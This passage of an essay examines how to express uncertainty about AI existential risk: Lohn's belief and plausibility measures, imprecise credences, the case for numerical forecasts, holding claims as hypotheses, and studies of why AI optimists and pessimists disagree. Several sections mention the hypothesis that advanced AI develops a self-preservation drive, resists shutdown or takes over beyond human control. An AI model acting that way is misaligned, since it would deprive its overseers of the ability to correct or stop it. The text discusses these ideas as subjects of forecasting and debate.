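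For the die, that formula gives 1/3, because it assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who thought each hidden side was equally likely to have a star or be blank would say 5/12. So converting between Belief and probability requires an assumption about the unknown part, and for AI, nearly everything may be unknown.

### The same Belief at 25% and 0.1%

Lohn uses this to reinterpret a study in which a group worried about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of skeptics put it at 0.1%. He shows that the two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe.

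| | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe (Belief) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Plausibility of catastrophe | 0.5005 | 0.9985 |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |

With these numbers, the groups agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is. But the skeptics think there is a lot of evidence against it, while the worried group thinks almost nothing is known. Arguing about whether AI could kill everyone would then be a waste of time, and the groups should instead discuss the reasons for thinking it won't.

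Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, but thinks the groups' arguments make it more likely that they also differed in Belief. The example still shows that a figure of 25% may be based on very little evidence. If the worried group's certainty of no catastrophe fell from 0.0015 to 0.0005, a change of a tenth of a percentage point, their probability of catastrophe would rise from 25% to 50%.

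Plausibility has the opposite weakness. It is close to 1 for almost anything people know little about, so a government can't use it to decide which of many poorly understood dangers to deal with first. Lohn recognises that high Plausibility might motivate more aggressive policies. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns could object that ignorance alone would then be a reason to restrict people.

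### Combining two experts

Lohn's method also needs a way to combine opinions. Suppose one expert is 15% certain that a catastrophe will happen and another is 20% certain. Suppose too that both are sure about the rest, so they are 85% and 80% certain that it won't. Treating them as independent, Lohn multiplies their confidence in each pair of outcomes:

- Both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
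- They contradict each other: (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29

The two best-known rules differ in what they do with the 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it, since a catastrophe can't both happen and not happen, and scales up the rest to add to 1. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the 0.29 as ignorance, because the contradiction suggests that the experts know less than they think. Belief stays at 3%, but Plausibility rises to 32%.

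If the experts meant instead that they were ignorant about the rest, nothing they said would conflict and the two rules would agree.

| What the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

The rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it treats the experts as separate sources of evidence, each pointing strongly towards safety. Two independent negative tests should likewise reassure a patient more than one. Experts who have read the same articles are not separate sources, so for them Lohn recommends a method that, when there is no ignorance, amounts to taking the geometric mean of their odds. That gives about 17%.

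Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong when experts disagree strongly. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. Yager's rule gives it a Belief of 0.01% and counts nearly everything else as ignorance, which is much closer to what a sensible patient would conclude. AI experts disagree almost as strongly as these doctors, so the choice of rule matters.

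Lohn calls the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results an important shortcoming. He also admits that asking for Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt "to quantify the unknowable", and that governments should be as skeptical of these answers as of probabilities. The answers might be less accurate than probabilities, since forecasters have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert is right.

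His practical proposal doesn't depend on settling any of this. Policymakers would still ask experts for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Policymakers could then at least distinguish an expert who has studied good evidence and concluded that the risk is 25% from one who has almost no evidence.

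### A range instead of a number

Philosophers have a different way to represent thin evidence. A person with an imprecise credence has a set of probabilities, often a range, instead of a single probability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, instead of at 40%.

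The set works like a committee whose members each have a precise credence. If every member thinks rain is more likely than snow, so does the person. If the members disagree, the person has no opinion on which is more likely. This fits Keynes's view that some probabilities can't be ranked against each other, which would be impossible if each were a single number.

When evidence arrives, each member of the committee updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose someone's probabilities for an AI catastrophe range from 0.1% to 25%, and they see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The new range is 0.3% to 50%. But a person who tries to express complete ignorance by including every number between 0 and 1 can't learn from evidence like this, because although each member's probability changes, together they still cover every number between 0 and 1.

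The main difficulty with this view is deciding how to act. If a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion in a catastrophe, it is worth buying when the probability of the catastrophe is above 1%. A person whose range is 0.1% to 25% has committee members on both sides of that threshold. One rule permits either choice, so it doesn't help them decide. Another requires them to prepare for the worst case, which lets the member who gives the highest probability decide alone. They could use the middle of the range, but then the width of the range would not affect the decision.

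Elga, who also defended giving equal weight to peers, turned this difficulty into an argument that credences should be precise. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), he describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident anyone should be that the next object will be toothpaste, and a precise answer seems silly, but Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would have a precise credence.

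His argument uses two bets on the same claim, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so someone who knows both bets are coming and cares only about money would be foolish to refuse both.

Anyone with a precise credence will take at least one of the bets, because Bet A looks good to anyone below 60% and Bet B to anyone above 40%. But if a person's credence ranges from 10% to 80%, Bet A has an expected loss of $5 at 80%, and Bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%. A rule that allows people to refuse any bet with an expected loss at some probability in their range therefore allows this person to refuse both.

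An obvious repair is to require anyone who refuses Bet A to take Bet B. Elga objects that refusing Bet A changes neither what Bet B pays nor the evidence about the claim, so it would be strange if Bet B were compulsory for this person but optional for someone with the same credences who was never offered Bet A. A defender of imprecise credences can reply that people often judge a plan as a whole, and that someone who expects both bets should plan to take both and stick to the plan.

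Even if Elga is right, he has shown only that a rational person needs some precise credence, not which one. Somebody who arbitrarily picks 3% as the probability of extinction from AI will not give up the $5, but will know no more about AI than before. An arbitrary number would also not help a government that needs to justify a decision to the public.

### The case for keeping numbers

Defenders of numerical estimates can admit most of this. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. But Karger later helped run the largest such tournament.

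He told Rodriguez that people who make decisions about complex subjects already rely on forecasts, whether they state them or not. Legislators who hold a hearing on the dangers of AI are assuming that those dangers are big enough to discuss. Published estimates give people a starting point, even if the estimates are wrong, because people can say whether they are more or less worried and explain why. He compares this with inflation, for which economists have collected professional forecasts since the 1960s. The comparison is weaker for forecasts of extinction, though, because they can't be checked every year against what happened, as inflation forecasts can.

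A choice implies a range of probabilities. A government that refuses to buy the $1 billion safety measure is acting as if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, even if its ministers insist that they have no estimate. But it would make the same choice at 0.5% as at one in 30 million, so a decision rarely requires the kind of precision that Narayanan and Kapoor find absurd.

Giving probabilities as numbers can reveal disagreements that words hide. Rodriguez pointed out that people who call the risk from AI "high" might mean 2%, which is high for the end of humanity, or 80%. Karger's team spent about six months writing definitions so that forecasters who disagreed would be disagreeing about the same event. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, one put the probability of doom above 90% and the other below 0.1%. That gap explains why they wanted different policies,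 even if neither figure is accurate.

Both sides cite Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. She described herself as an optimist about AI and put her p(doom) at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would expect an optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower, conclude that such numbers are not much use because people interpret them too differently. But if she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed the difference.

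Numbers also let other people score forecasts against what happens. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which is interested in predicting mass atrocities, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when forecasters had to use words or a scale with few categories. The most accurate forecasters lost the most information. One of her co-authors, Jeffrey Friedman, said the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. That is evidence against replacing numbers with words in general, though atrocities, while rare, have past cases to study.

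Avoiding numbers causes problems in AI policy too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that analysts of catastrophic risk usually express their uncertainty through narrative or scenarios instead of explicit probabilities, and that their work is hard to use for deciding which precautions to take first or how much risk to accept.

Karger recommends testing a decision with each group's figures, rather than choosing one group of forecasters or assuming that the truth lies somewhere between them. If the decision is the same at the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, it doesn't matter much which group is right. If it changes, the case for it depends on a number nobody knows. The framing experiment suggests that the range tested should be much wider.

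This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice to choose policies that make sense across many estimates of the risk. A measure with few downsides, such as letting outside evaluators test new models, might easily meet that standard. A halt to AI development would have much larger downsides, and whether it is justified could depend on whether the probability is 3% or 0.003%. Narayanan and Kapoor would not halt development on such weak evidence, but someone more worried would object to continuing it for the same reason.

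## The view that claims about AI's future should be held as hypotheses

A researcher who cannot say whether the chance of rapid transformation is 1% or 30% still has to decide what to work on. Somebody has to look for better evidence, and people usually look with some idea of what they expect to find. Several philosophers therefore think a person can reasonably commit to a claim without being entitled to believe it. They mostly had disputes in philosophy in mind, but in the AI debate, too, well-informed people have argued for years without agreeing.

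### Leaning towards an answer

Palmira gives the example of Sophie, a philosopher who thinks there is a meaningful difference between what people can know by thought alone and what they can know only from experience. Philosophers are about evenly split on this. Sophie's colleague John disagrees with her, and neither side has decisive evidence. If Sophie simply followed the evidence, she would apparently have to give both answers equal attention.

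Palmira thinks this would make her a worse philosopher. Psychologists have found that people reason more efficiently when they defend their own views, and work harder to find faults in views they reject. Groups whose members disagree are also better at re-examining their premises and correcting biased searches for information. In some of these experiments, groups with real disagreements did better than groups where someone only played devil's advocate. Sophie and John should therefore both keep defending their answers, though neither has good enough evidence to believe their own.

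Palmira recommends that they hold their answers as hypotheses. A hypothesis leaves the question open, unlike a belief, and directs their work in a way that a credence alone does not. Sophie also differs from someone who suspends judgement, because she still favours one answer. Acceptance, in the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's sense, is closer to hypothesis. It is a decision to reason as if a claim were true, whatever one feels about it. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent while suspecting otherwise. But one cannot simply decide to have a hypothesis in Palmira's sense, because that requires leaning towards the claim.

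The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen uses "acceptance" differently. He thinks a scientist who accepts a theory commits to working with it, but has to believe only that it is right about everything people can observe. On this view, a physicist could spend her career studying electrons without believing they exist.

According to Palmira, a hypothesis is rational if forming it is the best feasible way to make progress towards an answer. Whether it is rational depends partly on how the person came to hold it. Suppose Lucy and Luke lean towards opposite answers, and each leaning happens to be the most useful one for the inquiry. Luke chose his answer because the papers defending it have prettier graphs, while Lucy is good at noticing when an answer has merit. Only Lucy's hypothesis is rational, because Luke's is useful only by luck.

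The word "feasible" allows for human limits. Climbers check their knots every time because they can't reliably tell when they have made a mistake. Similarly, few people can argue energetically for a view while staying perfectly unbiased about it. Palmira therefore accepts that a hypothesis can be rational even if confirmation bias helped to produce it, and even if the evidence favours the opposite answer.

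This is a large concession, since a belief formed in that way would be irrational. Palmira defends it by arguing that a hypothesis, unlike a belief, is not meant to represent the world accurately. There is also evidence that people in groups with mixed opinions respond to especially strong counterarguments, which limits the damage from bias. But this safeguard works only if people with opposing views argue with each other, so it does not protect someone who discusses AI only with members of their own camp.

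### The duty to double-check

In Palmira's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Andrea adds up the cost of her dinner and correctly gets $45. A trustworthy source then tells her she has taken a pill that very probably disrupts her arithmetic without her noticing. The pill hasn't affected her, but she doesn't know that. Philosophers call the source's warning higher-order evidence, or evidence about how well a person has handled their other evidence. Palmira argues that Andrea ought to double-check the total, and that she can't rationally go on believing her answer in the meantime.

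A peer's disagreement is higher-order evidence too. In *The Rational Inquirer*, Palmira argues that two peers who disagree should both double-check, but that each may keep their original leaning as a hypothesis while they do so. Conciliationists advise two diners who disagree about a bill on how confident to be, while Palmira advises them to recheck the sum. The diners will soon agree, because sums can be checked quickly and reliably.

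No such check exists for forecasts of superintelligence, but Erdil and Kokotajlo can still re-examine particular steps, such as how far AI could speed up AI research without more hardware. The AI Futures Project's repeated revisions of its dates are a reasonable example of double-checking. A check by people who use a different model would be more useful, just as Andrea would do better to borrow a calculator than to repeat the sum in her head.

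In *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, Falbo denies that people must always inquire further when they receive such evidence. She thinks that whether to do so is mainly a practical question, and that a person can sometimes respond rationally without inquiring further. A busy voter who learns that experts disagree about AI could just become less confident. Palmira's duty is more convincing for people who argue about AI for a living.

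### Defending a view that is probably false

Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the moth's bright colours warn predators that it is poisonous. A newer theory is that the moths use the colours to signal to each other. Ellie thinks the older theory is more likely, but few people are working on the new one, so she takes it up. She looks for evidence, defends the theory against objections and sometimes asserts that it is right. Outside work, she admits she doesn't believe it.

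Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude "endorsement". Someone who endorses a theory uses it to plan their research and feels obliged to defend it. They may think it is probably false, as long as they do not know it is false. On Palmira's stricter account, Ellie could have the signalling theory as her hypothesis only if she also felt some inclination towards it.

The reasons for endorsing a theory don't have to be reasons for thinking it true. Ellie might endorse her theory because it is easy to test or because other researchers have neglected it. But Fleisher doesn't count every benefit as a scientific reason. Researchers may think more clearly if their laboratory is next to a good sandwich shop, but that isn't a scientific reason to choose the theory studied there. Fleisher thinks access to a brain scanner can be a good reason to pursue a theory that needs one. Access to an AI company's unreleased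 models could be a good reason in the same way, but the high salary that may come with the same job could not.

In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett proposes an attitude he calls disagreement-insulated inclination. A philosopher should set aside other philosophers' opinions and ask which view the arguments seem to support, much as a juror has to ignore a video the judge has ruled inadmissible. She can then sincerely defend that view, even if she would bet against it because so many able people reject it.

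Barnett shows how this can help a group. Five people have a minute to solve a logic problem with two possible answers, and then they vote. Vi, who votes first, is right 90% of the time, and each of the others is right 75% of the time. If the others copy Vi, the team is right 90% of the time. If everyone votes for the answer they reached themselves, the majority is right about 93% of the time. A player who disagrees with Vi is probably wrong, but the team does better when that player votes for their own answer anyway.

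The calculation assumes that the players make mistakes independently, so people who got their arguments about AI from the same few essays and podcasts may gain much less from voting according to their own judgment.

### Why a field gains from rival hypotheses

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do badly if all its members pursue the most probable theory. Fleisher illustrates the problem with two rival theories, A with an 80% chance of being true and B with a 20% chance. If all the researchers choose A and it is false, nobody will have investigated the correct theory.

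Suppose there are five researchers. If a theory is true, each person working on it has an independent 50% chance of establishing that. (These two figures are invented.)

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that someone establishes the true theory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 77.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 85% |
| 3 | 2 | 85% |
| 0 | 5 | about 19% |

The fifth researcher to work on theory A raises the chance of success by only 2.5 percentage points, because four people are already likely to establish A if it is true. The same person would add 10 points by working alone on theory B. The field therefore does best if someone works on B, even though everyone, including that person, thinks B is probably false.

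Kitcher and the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that ambition can produce roughly this distribution. Scientists want credit for discoveries, and each gets less of it on a crowded project. Fleisher thinks a researcher who cares only about the truth also has reason to choose a less crowded project, since she can see where her work would help most. He gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who risked their careers on the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers when the consensus was that it was false. They were right, though people are more likely to remember the unpopular theories that succeeded than the many that failed.

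In the AI debate, this argument supports studying neglected hypotheses on every side, whether or not the researcher believes them. If nearly all the economists who study AI assume that it will spread slowly, another economist may learn more by working out what rapid transformation would do to wages. Similarly, an AI company where nearly everyone expects rapid transformation could use someone who studies why hospitals are slow to adopt its products.

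However, rival hypotheses help only while the question is open. The philosopher Kevin Zollman calls the useful condition "transient diversity", in which a community explores several theories in parallel and then reaches a consensus. A field that kept 20% of its researchers on every refuted theory would waste most of their time. The models also assume that researchers will recognise the right answer when one of them finds it. That is plausible for a question about a moth's wings, but less plausible for whether people could control a superintelligence, because nobody can run the decisive experiment safely.

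### Worldviews, scenarios and the word "hypothetical"

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. Nobody can be 70% confident in a worldview in the way they can be 70% confident that it will rain. People use a worldview to decide which comparisons to draw and which questions to ask, such as how quickly factories adopted electricity. Adopting a worldview in this way is close to endorsing it, which helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor have not attached probabilities to theirs.

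But their essay also makes claims that people can believe or doubt, including that AI will take decades to transform the economy, and it recommends policies. A reader could adopt the worldview as a guide to research without having enough reason to accept that timeline, let alone to base a law on it.

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, so it makes little sense to believe all of it or even to lean towards it. Its central claim, that AI will take over AI research and then improve very quickly, works better as a hypothesis. A researcher could use the story to work out which early signs to look for. The scenario also includes medians for some of the main events, which other people can score as credences. A vivid story may still lead readers to believe something the medians do not support.

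Yudkowsky and Soares ask for more than either of these. They want governments to treat the unqualified claim in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as true.

People who call a danger from AI "hypothetical" often mean that nobody needs to take it seriously. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, objected to this use of the word while arguing with someone who considered AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely and thought it unwise to plan one's life around hypothetical scenarios. Byrnes replied that a hypothetical risk is one that somebody has a hypothesis about, and that some hypotheses are true. He thinks the hypothesis about superintelligent AI taking over is one of the true ones. A person who considers a takeover unlikely should say so, because others can then ask for reasons, whereas calling it "hypothetical" implies that it is unlikely without committing the speaker to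 that claim.

His opponent answered that nobody can predict the content of future science, since predicting a discovery in detail amounts to making it. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including the forecast that AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely. Byrnes made a similar point against the narrower claim that a new approach to AI could hardly go from obscure papers to AGI within seven years. If nobody can know how long that would take, nobody can know that it would take more than seven.

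He also argued that a threat can be worth preparing for even if its probability is 10%, 1% or sometimes less. His example was nuclear terrorism, which governments work to prevent without being sure that any terrorist is currently trying to get a bomb. Calling a claim a hypothesis therefore doesn't determine how much anyone should do about it.

### One person, three reports

Suppose an economist, Lena, thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years. She has built a research programme on the hypothesis that it will. She has also paid $1,000 for retraining that would save her from losing $50,000 of income if the transformation happens.

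Her payment is a good one if the chance of transformation is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. At 10%, she expects to save 0.10 × 50 = 5 units for the 1 she spends. (If the retraining had only a 50% chance of protecting her income, the threshold would be 4%.)

| What Lena reports | The question it answers | What would show that she got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A credence of 10% | How likely is it? | Claims that she gives 10% come true much more or less often than one time in ten |
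| A research programme | What is worth investigating? | Other work would have taught her field more |
| A payment of 1 unit | What should she do now? | The probability she should have used was below 2%, or cheaper protection was available |

Only a credence can be well or badly calibrated. Suppose Lena faces 100 unrelated questions, and each time she gives a credence of 10%, starts a research programme and pays 1 unit for protection against a loss of 50. If she is perfectly calibrated, about ten of the events will happen. She will have spent 100 units to avoid losing about 500, so her payments were sensible even though she didn't need the protection in about 90 cases. About 90 of her research programmes will have explored hypotheses that turned out to be false, but these shouldn't be scored as failed predictions, because she never predicted that the hypotheses were true.

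If only four of the events happen, Lena's credences were much too high. But her payments still saved more than they cost, 200 units against 100, because 4% is above the threshold. The research may also have been worthwhile, depending on what people learned from it. So evidence that she is badly calibrated would not by itself show that she prepared too much or studied the wrong subject.

It is also hard to infer one report from another. The payment shows only that Lena's credence is probably above 2%, and her research programme shows even less, because she might have chosen a long shot that other economists had neglected. Someone who knows about her research and retraining could easily conclude that she is sure the transformation is coming.

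Whether Lena has a hypothesis in Palmira's sense depends on why her credence is so low. If the arguments for rapid transformation seem right to her, but she settles on 10% because most of the experts she respects reject them, she can still lean towards the claim. Barnett compares this to an optical illusion in which two patches of the same shade still look different after the viewer learns that they match. If the arguments also seem weak to Lena, she can't have Palmira's attitude, but she can still endorse the claim as Ellie endorses hers.

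### Acting on a hypothesis

Lena needed some idea of the probability to judge her payment. Defenders of hypotheses and endorsements mostly agree that these attitudes can't replace credences when people have to act. Fleisher says in *A Defense of Endorsement* that people who bet, build things or advise governments should follow their beliefs and credences.

Barnett's example is Holly, one of 50 doctors who both treat an illness and do research on it. She and four others think drug Y works better, while the other 45 prefer drug X. In past disputes of this kind, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should give her patients X, but it may make sense for her to study Y. Similarly, Barnett thinks a governor who privately likes a policy should veto it if nearly all the experts expect it to do harm. But he thinks a member of an expert committee who likes the policy should argue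 for it, so that colleagues can find any mistake.

People who think the evidence on AI is too weak to assign probabilities therefore can't avoid the problem by switching to hypotheses. The problem is smaller when a decision has a clear threshold. Lena can know that she should pay without choosing between 5% and 30%, but she still has to judge that the chance is above 2%.

Research is also harder to separate from action in AI than in Barnett's example, and Barnett himself says that the distinction may be less clear in real medicine. When a company trains a more powerful model partly to find out whether its safety methods still work, it is doing research, but it may also be putting other people at risk. The arguments for pursuing unlikely hypotheses show that a field can learn from them, but not that a researcher may test one on people who haven't agreed to it.

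### Hiding behind a hypothesis

A speaker could announce that superintelligence will arrive in three years, enjoy the attention, and then say the claim was only a hypothesis when it doesn't arrive. Fleisher answers a related worry about sincerity by distinguishing two kinds of assertion. Researchers expect to be believed when they report the result of an experiment, but they expect people to argue with them when they answer a disputed question. A philosopher who defends a theory at a conference and later admits to being only 40% confident in it has not deceived anyone, as long as the audience understood which kind of assertion it was.

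Public debate about AI often fails this condition. A social media post may reach millions of people who don't know the conventions of a seminar. Fleisher recognises that a claim can reach the wrong audience, but he thinks the benefits of committed debate outweigh the occasional confusion. He wants researchers to separate professional settings from public ones more carefully. That would be difficult in AI because the field's leading figures make many of their arguments on podcasts.

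In *Against Publishing Without Belief*, Basu argues that research communities benefit when authors believe what they argue for in print. She worries that academics, like journalists, have strong incentives to exaggerate. One study she cites found that the use of positive words such as "novel" and "innovative" in biomedical abstracts rose by 880% over about four decades. Fleisher replies that a rule requiring belief would make such problems worse, because authors who needed to publish would have a motive to convince themselves of their claims.

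A simpler remedy for the AI debate is for people to say how likely they think a claim is when they argue for it. If Lena writes, "I am defending this hypothesis, and I give it a 10% chance", nobody can reasonably accuse her of using the word "hypothesis" to avoid commitment. Asking for a probability also works against people who dismiss a danger as hypothetical. Someone who refuses to give a number can at least say whether they think the claim is more likely than not.

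### When a hypothesis becomes an identity

Researchers who commit to a hypothesis are supposed to keep pursuing it despite some evidence against it. In Fleisher's mathematical account of rational endorsement, once a researcher has endorsed a theory, continuing to endorse it becomes more valuable to them, so they stick with it even if its probability drops a long way. Without some inertia, people would abandon expensive projects at the first objection, even if that objection later turned out to be mistaken.

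From the outside, however, this can look just like loyalty to a camp. Fleisher requires people to give up a theory if they know it is false, but that may not help much with claims about the distant future, which may be impossible to refute before the date arrives. He also limits endorsement to a field of research, but someone famous for predicting doom, or for mocking those who predict it, keeps that reputation outside the field.

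If Lena keeps the three reports separate, she can lower her credence from 10% to 4% after disappointing results and still have good reasons to finish the project and keep up her retraining. If her credence never falls, whatever she finds, she probably isn't holding the claim as a hypothesis. Before she starts, she could write down which results would lower her credence and which would make her change projects, and give the list to a colleague who disagrees with her.

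## What the sides disagree about, and whether argument moves them

Lena can test herself by listing the results that would change her mind. Researchers have tried something similar with the AI camps, asking opponents which future events would bring their views closer together. Others have analysed the camps' arguments to find the claims that conflict. An experiment might settle a dispute about what will happen, but not one about what each side wants.

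### What podcast guests disagree about

Guests on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast often spend hours explaining why they fear AI or welcome it. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse nearly all of the first 493 episodes, from 2018 to March 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's comments on AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third chose between their answers or combined them. The models also labelled every premise as a claim about current or past facts, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition.

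They then paired each optimistic argument about a given risk with each pessimistic one by a different guest. For existential risk this gave 9,182 pairs, 82% of which had incompatible conclusions. The models searched the incompatible pairs for conflicting premises and separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the guests resolved a root one.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's AI methods, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks people can manage the danger from AI, while Yampolskiy thinks guaranteeing control of a superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven conflicts between their arguments. Four of these depend on a fifth, which is whether AI will improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards along the way. The other two are separate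 disagreements about whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether people's record of inventing countermeasures is good evidence of safety when a disaster allows no second chance.

The table shows the kinds of claim at the root of the disagreements in three debates. The figures in brackets are the shares we would expect if guests were equally likely to disagree about each premise.

| Type of claim | Existential risk (%) | Jobs (%) | AI companionship (%) |
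|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1 (28.6) | 37.8 (29.0) | 42.3 (24.0) |
| Forecasts | 25.7 (10.7) | 47.8 (18.9) | 10.7 (12.1) |
| Current or past facts | 19.0 (38.6) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.9 (34.2) |
| Values | 11.1 (16.6) | 6.7 (15.8) | 33.4 (25.6) |

Definitions account for most of the remainder. (The companionship figure for values counts all disagreements, not only roots.)

Guests stated many facts but seldom disputed each other's. On existential risk, they mostly disagreed about what causes what and what will happen. Optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises within each topic, and pessimists didn't rely more on values than optimists did.

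The debate about jobs depends even more on forecasts. Optimists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as they have after earlier waves of automation, while pessimists think this won't happen with AI because it can do mental work too. Values can still matter in particular disputes. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the people hurt by a change that is good on average need urgent help.

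Disagreements about values seem more common in the debate over AI companionship. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, says that talking to an AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but thinks contact with real people is better. Values made up a third of the disagreements in this debate, against an expected quarter. However, the debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the difference is not statistically significant.

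All of this comes from one podcast, whose host likes long technical conversations and chooses the guests. The language models used as coders seem to have extracted arguments reliably: two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. For the later sorting of disagreements into types, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models' classifications matched, which is weaker evidence because different models can make the same mistake.

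More seriously, the study covers only the reasoning guests offered in public. They left at least one premise unstated for about three-quarters of their conclusions, and were especially likely to leave out their values. The models filled these gaps with whatever premises the argument needed to make sense. This probably recovers a premise both sides accept, such as "extinction would be terrible", but is less likely to recover how many years of medical progress a guest would give up to make extinction slightly less likely.

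### Do the skeptics just know less?

If the camps mainly disagree about how AI will behave, the reason may be that one of them hasn't studied the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

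Their answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument relies on it.

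People who are already worried have more reason to do the reading, so the link between reading and worry doesn't show that skeptics would worry if they read more. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship, which they had presumably joined because they took the danger seriously. Someone might also know the argument without knowing its name. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the link may be stronger or weaker among experts in general.

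The most concerned respondents, for their part, were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. The clusters were also closer in their views than they sound. In the full sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

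### Eight weeks of argument

A better way to test whether ignorance explains the split is to have each side study the other's arguments. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to locate or settle their disagreement. They published the results in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

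The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended some of them. Others came through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a grave danger.

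For eight weeks the participants read, forecast, argued on an online forum and held video calls in which opponents summarised each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated how likely an existential catastrophe was by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years.

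| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two groups still did not overlap.

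The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. (The numbers may also hide some agreement, since Lohn showed that groups at 25% and 0.1% could see the evidence for catastrophe as equally strong.)

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations: that the groups did not understand each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the long run, or that they disagreed about something more basic than AI.

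They found moderate evidence against the first. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for the other's position, and these mostly matched the other side's own list. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the skeptics had left out the first item on the concerned group's list, the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

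### What a crux is worth

To test the second explanation, the participants looked for cruxes, which here meant questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change someone's forecast for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising.

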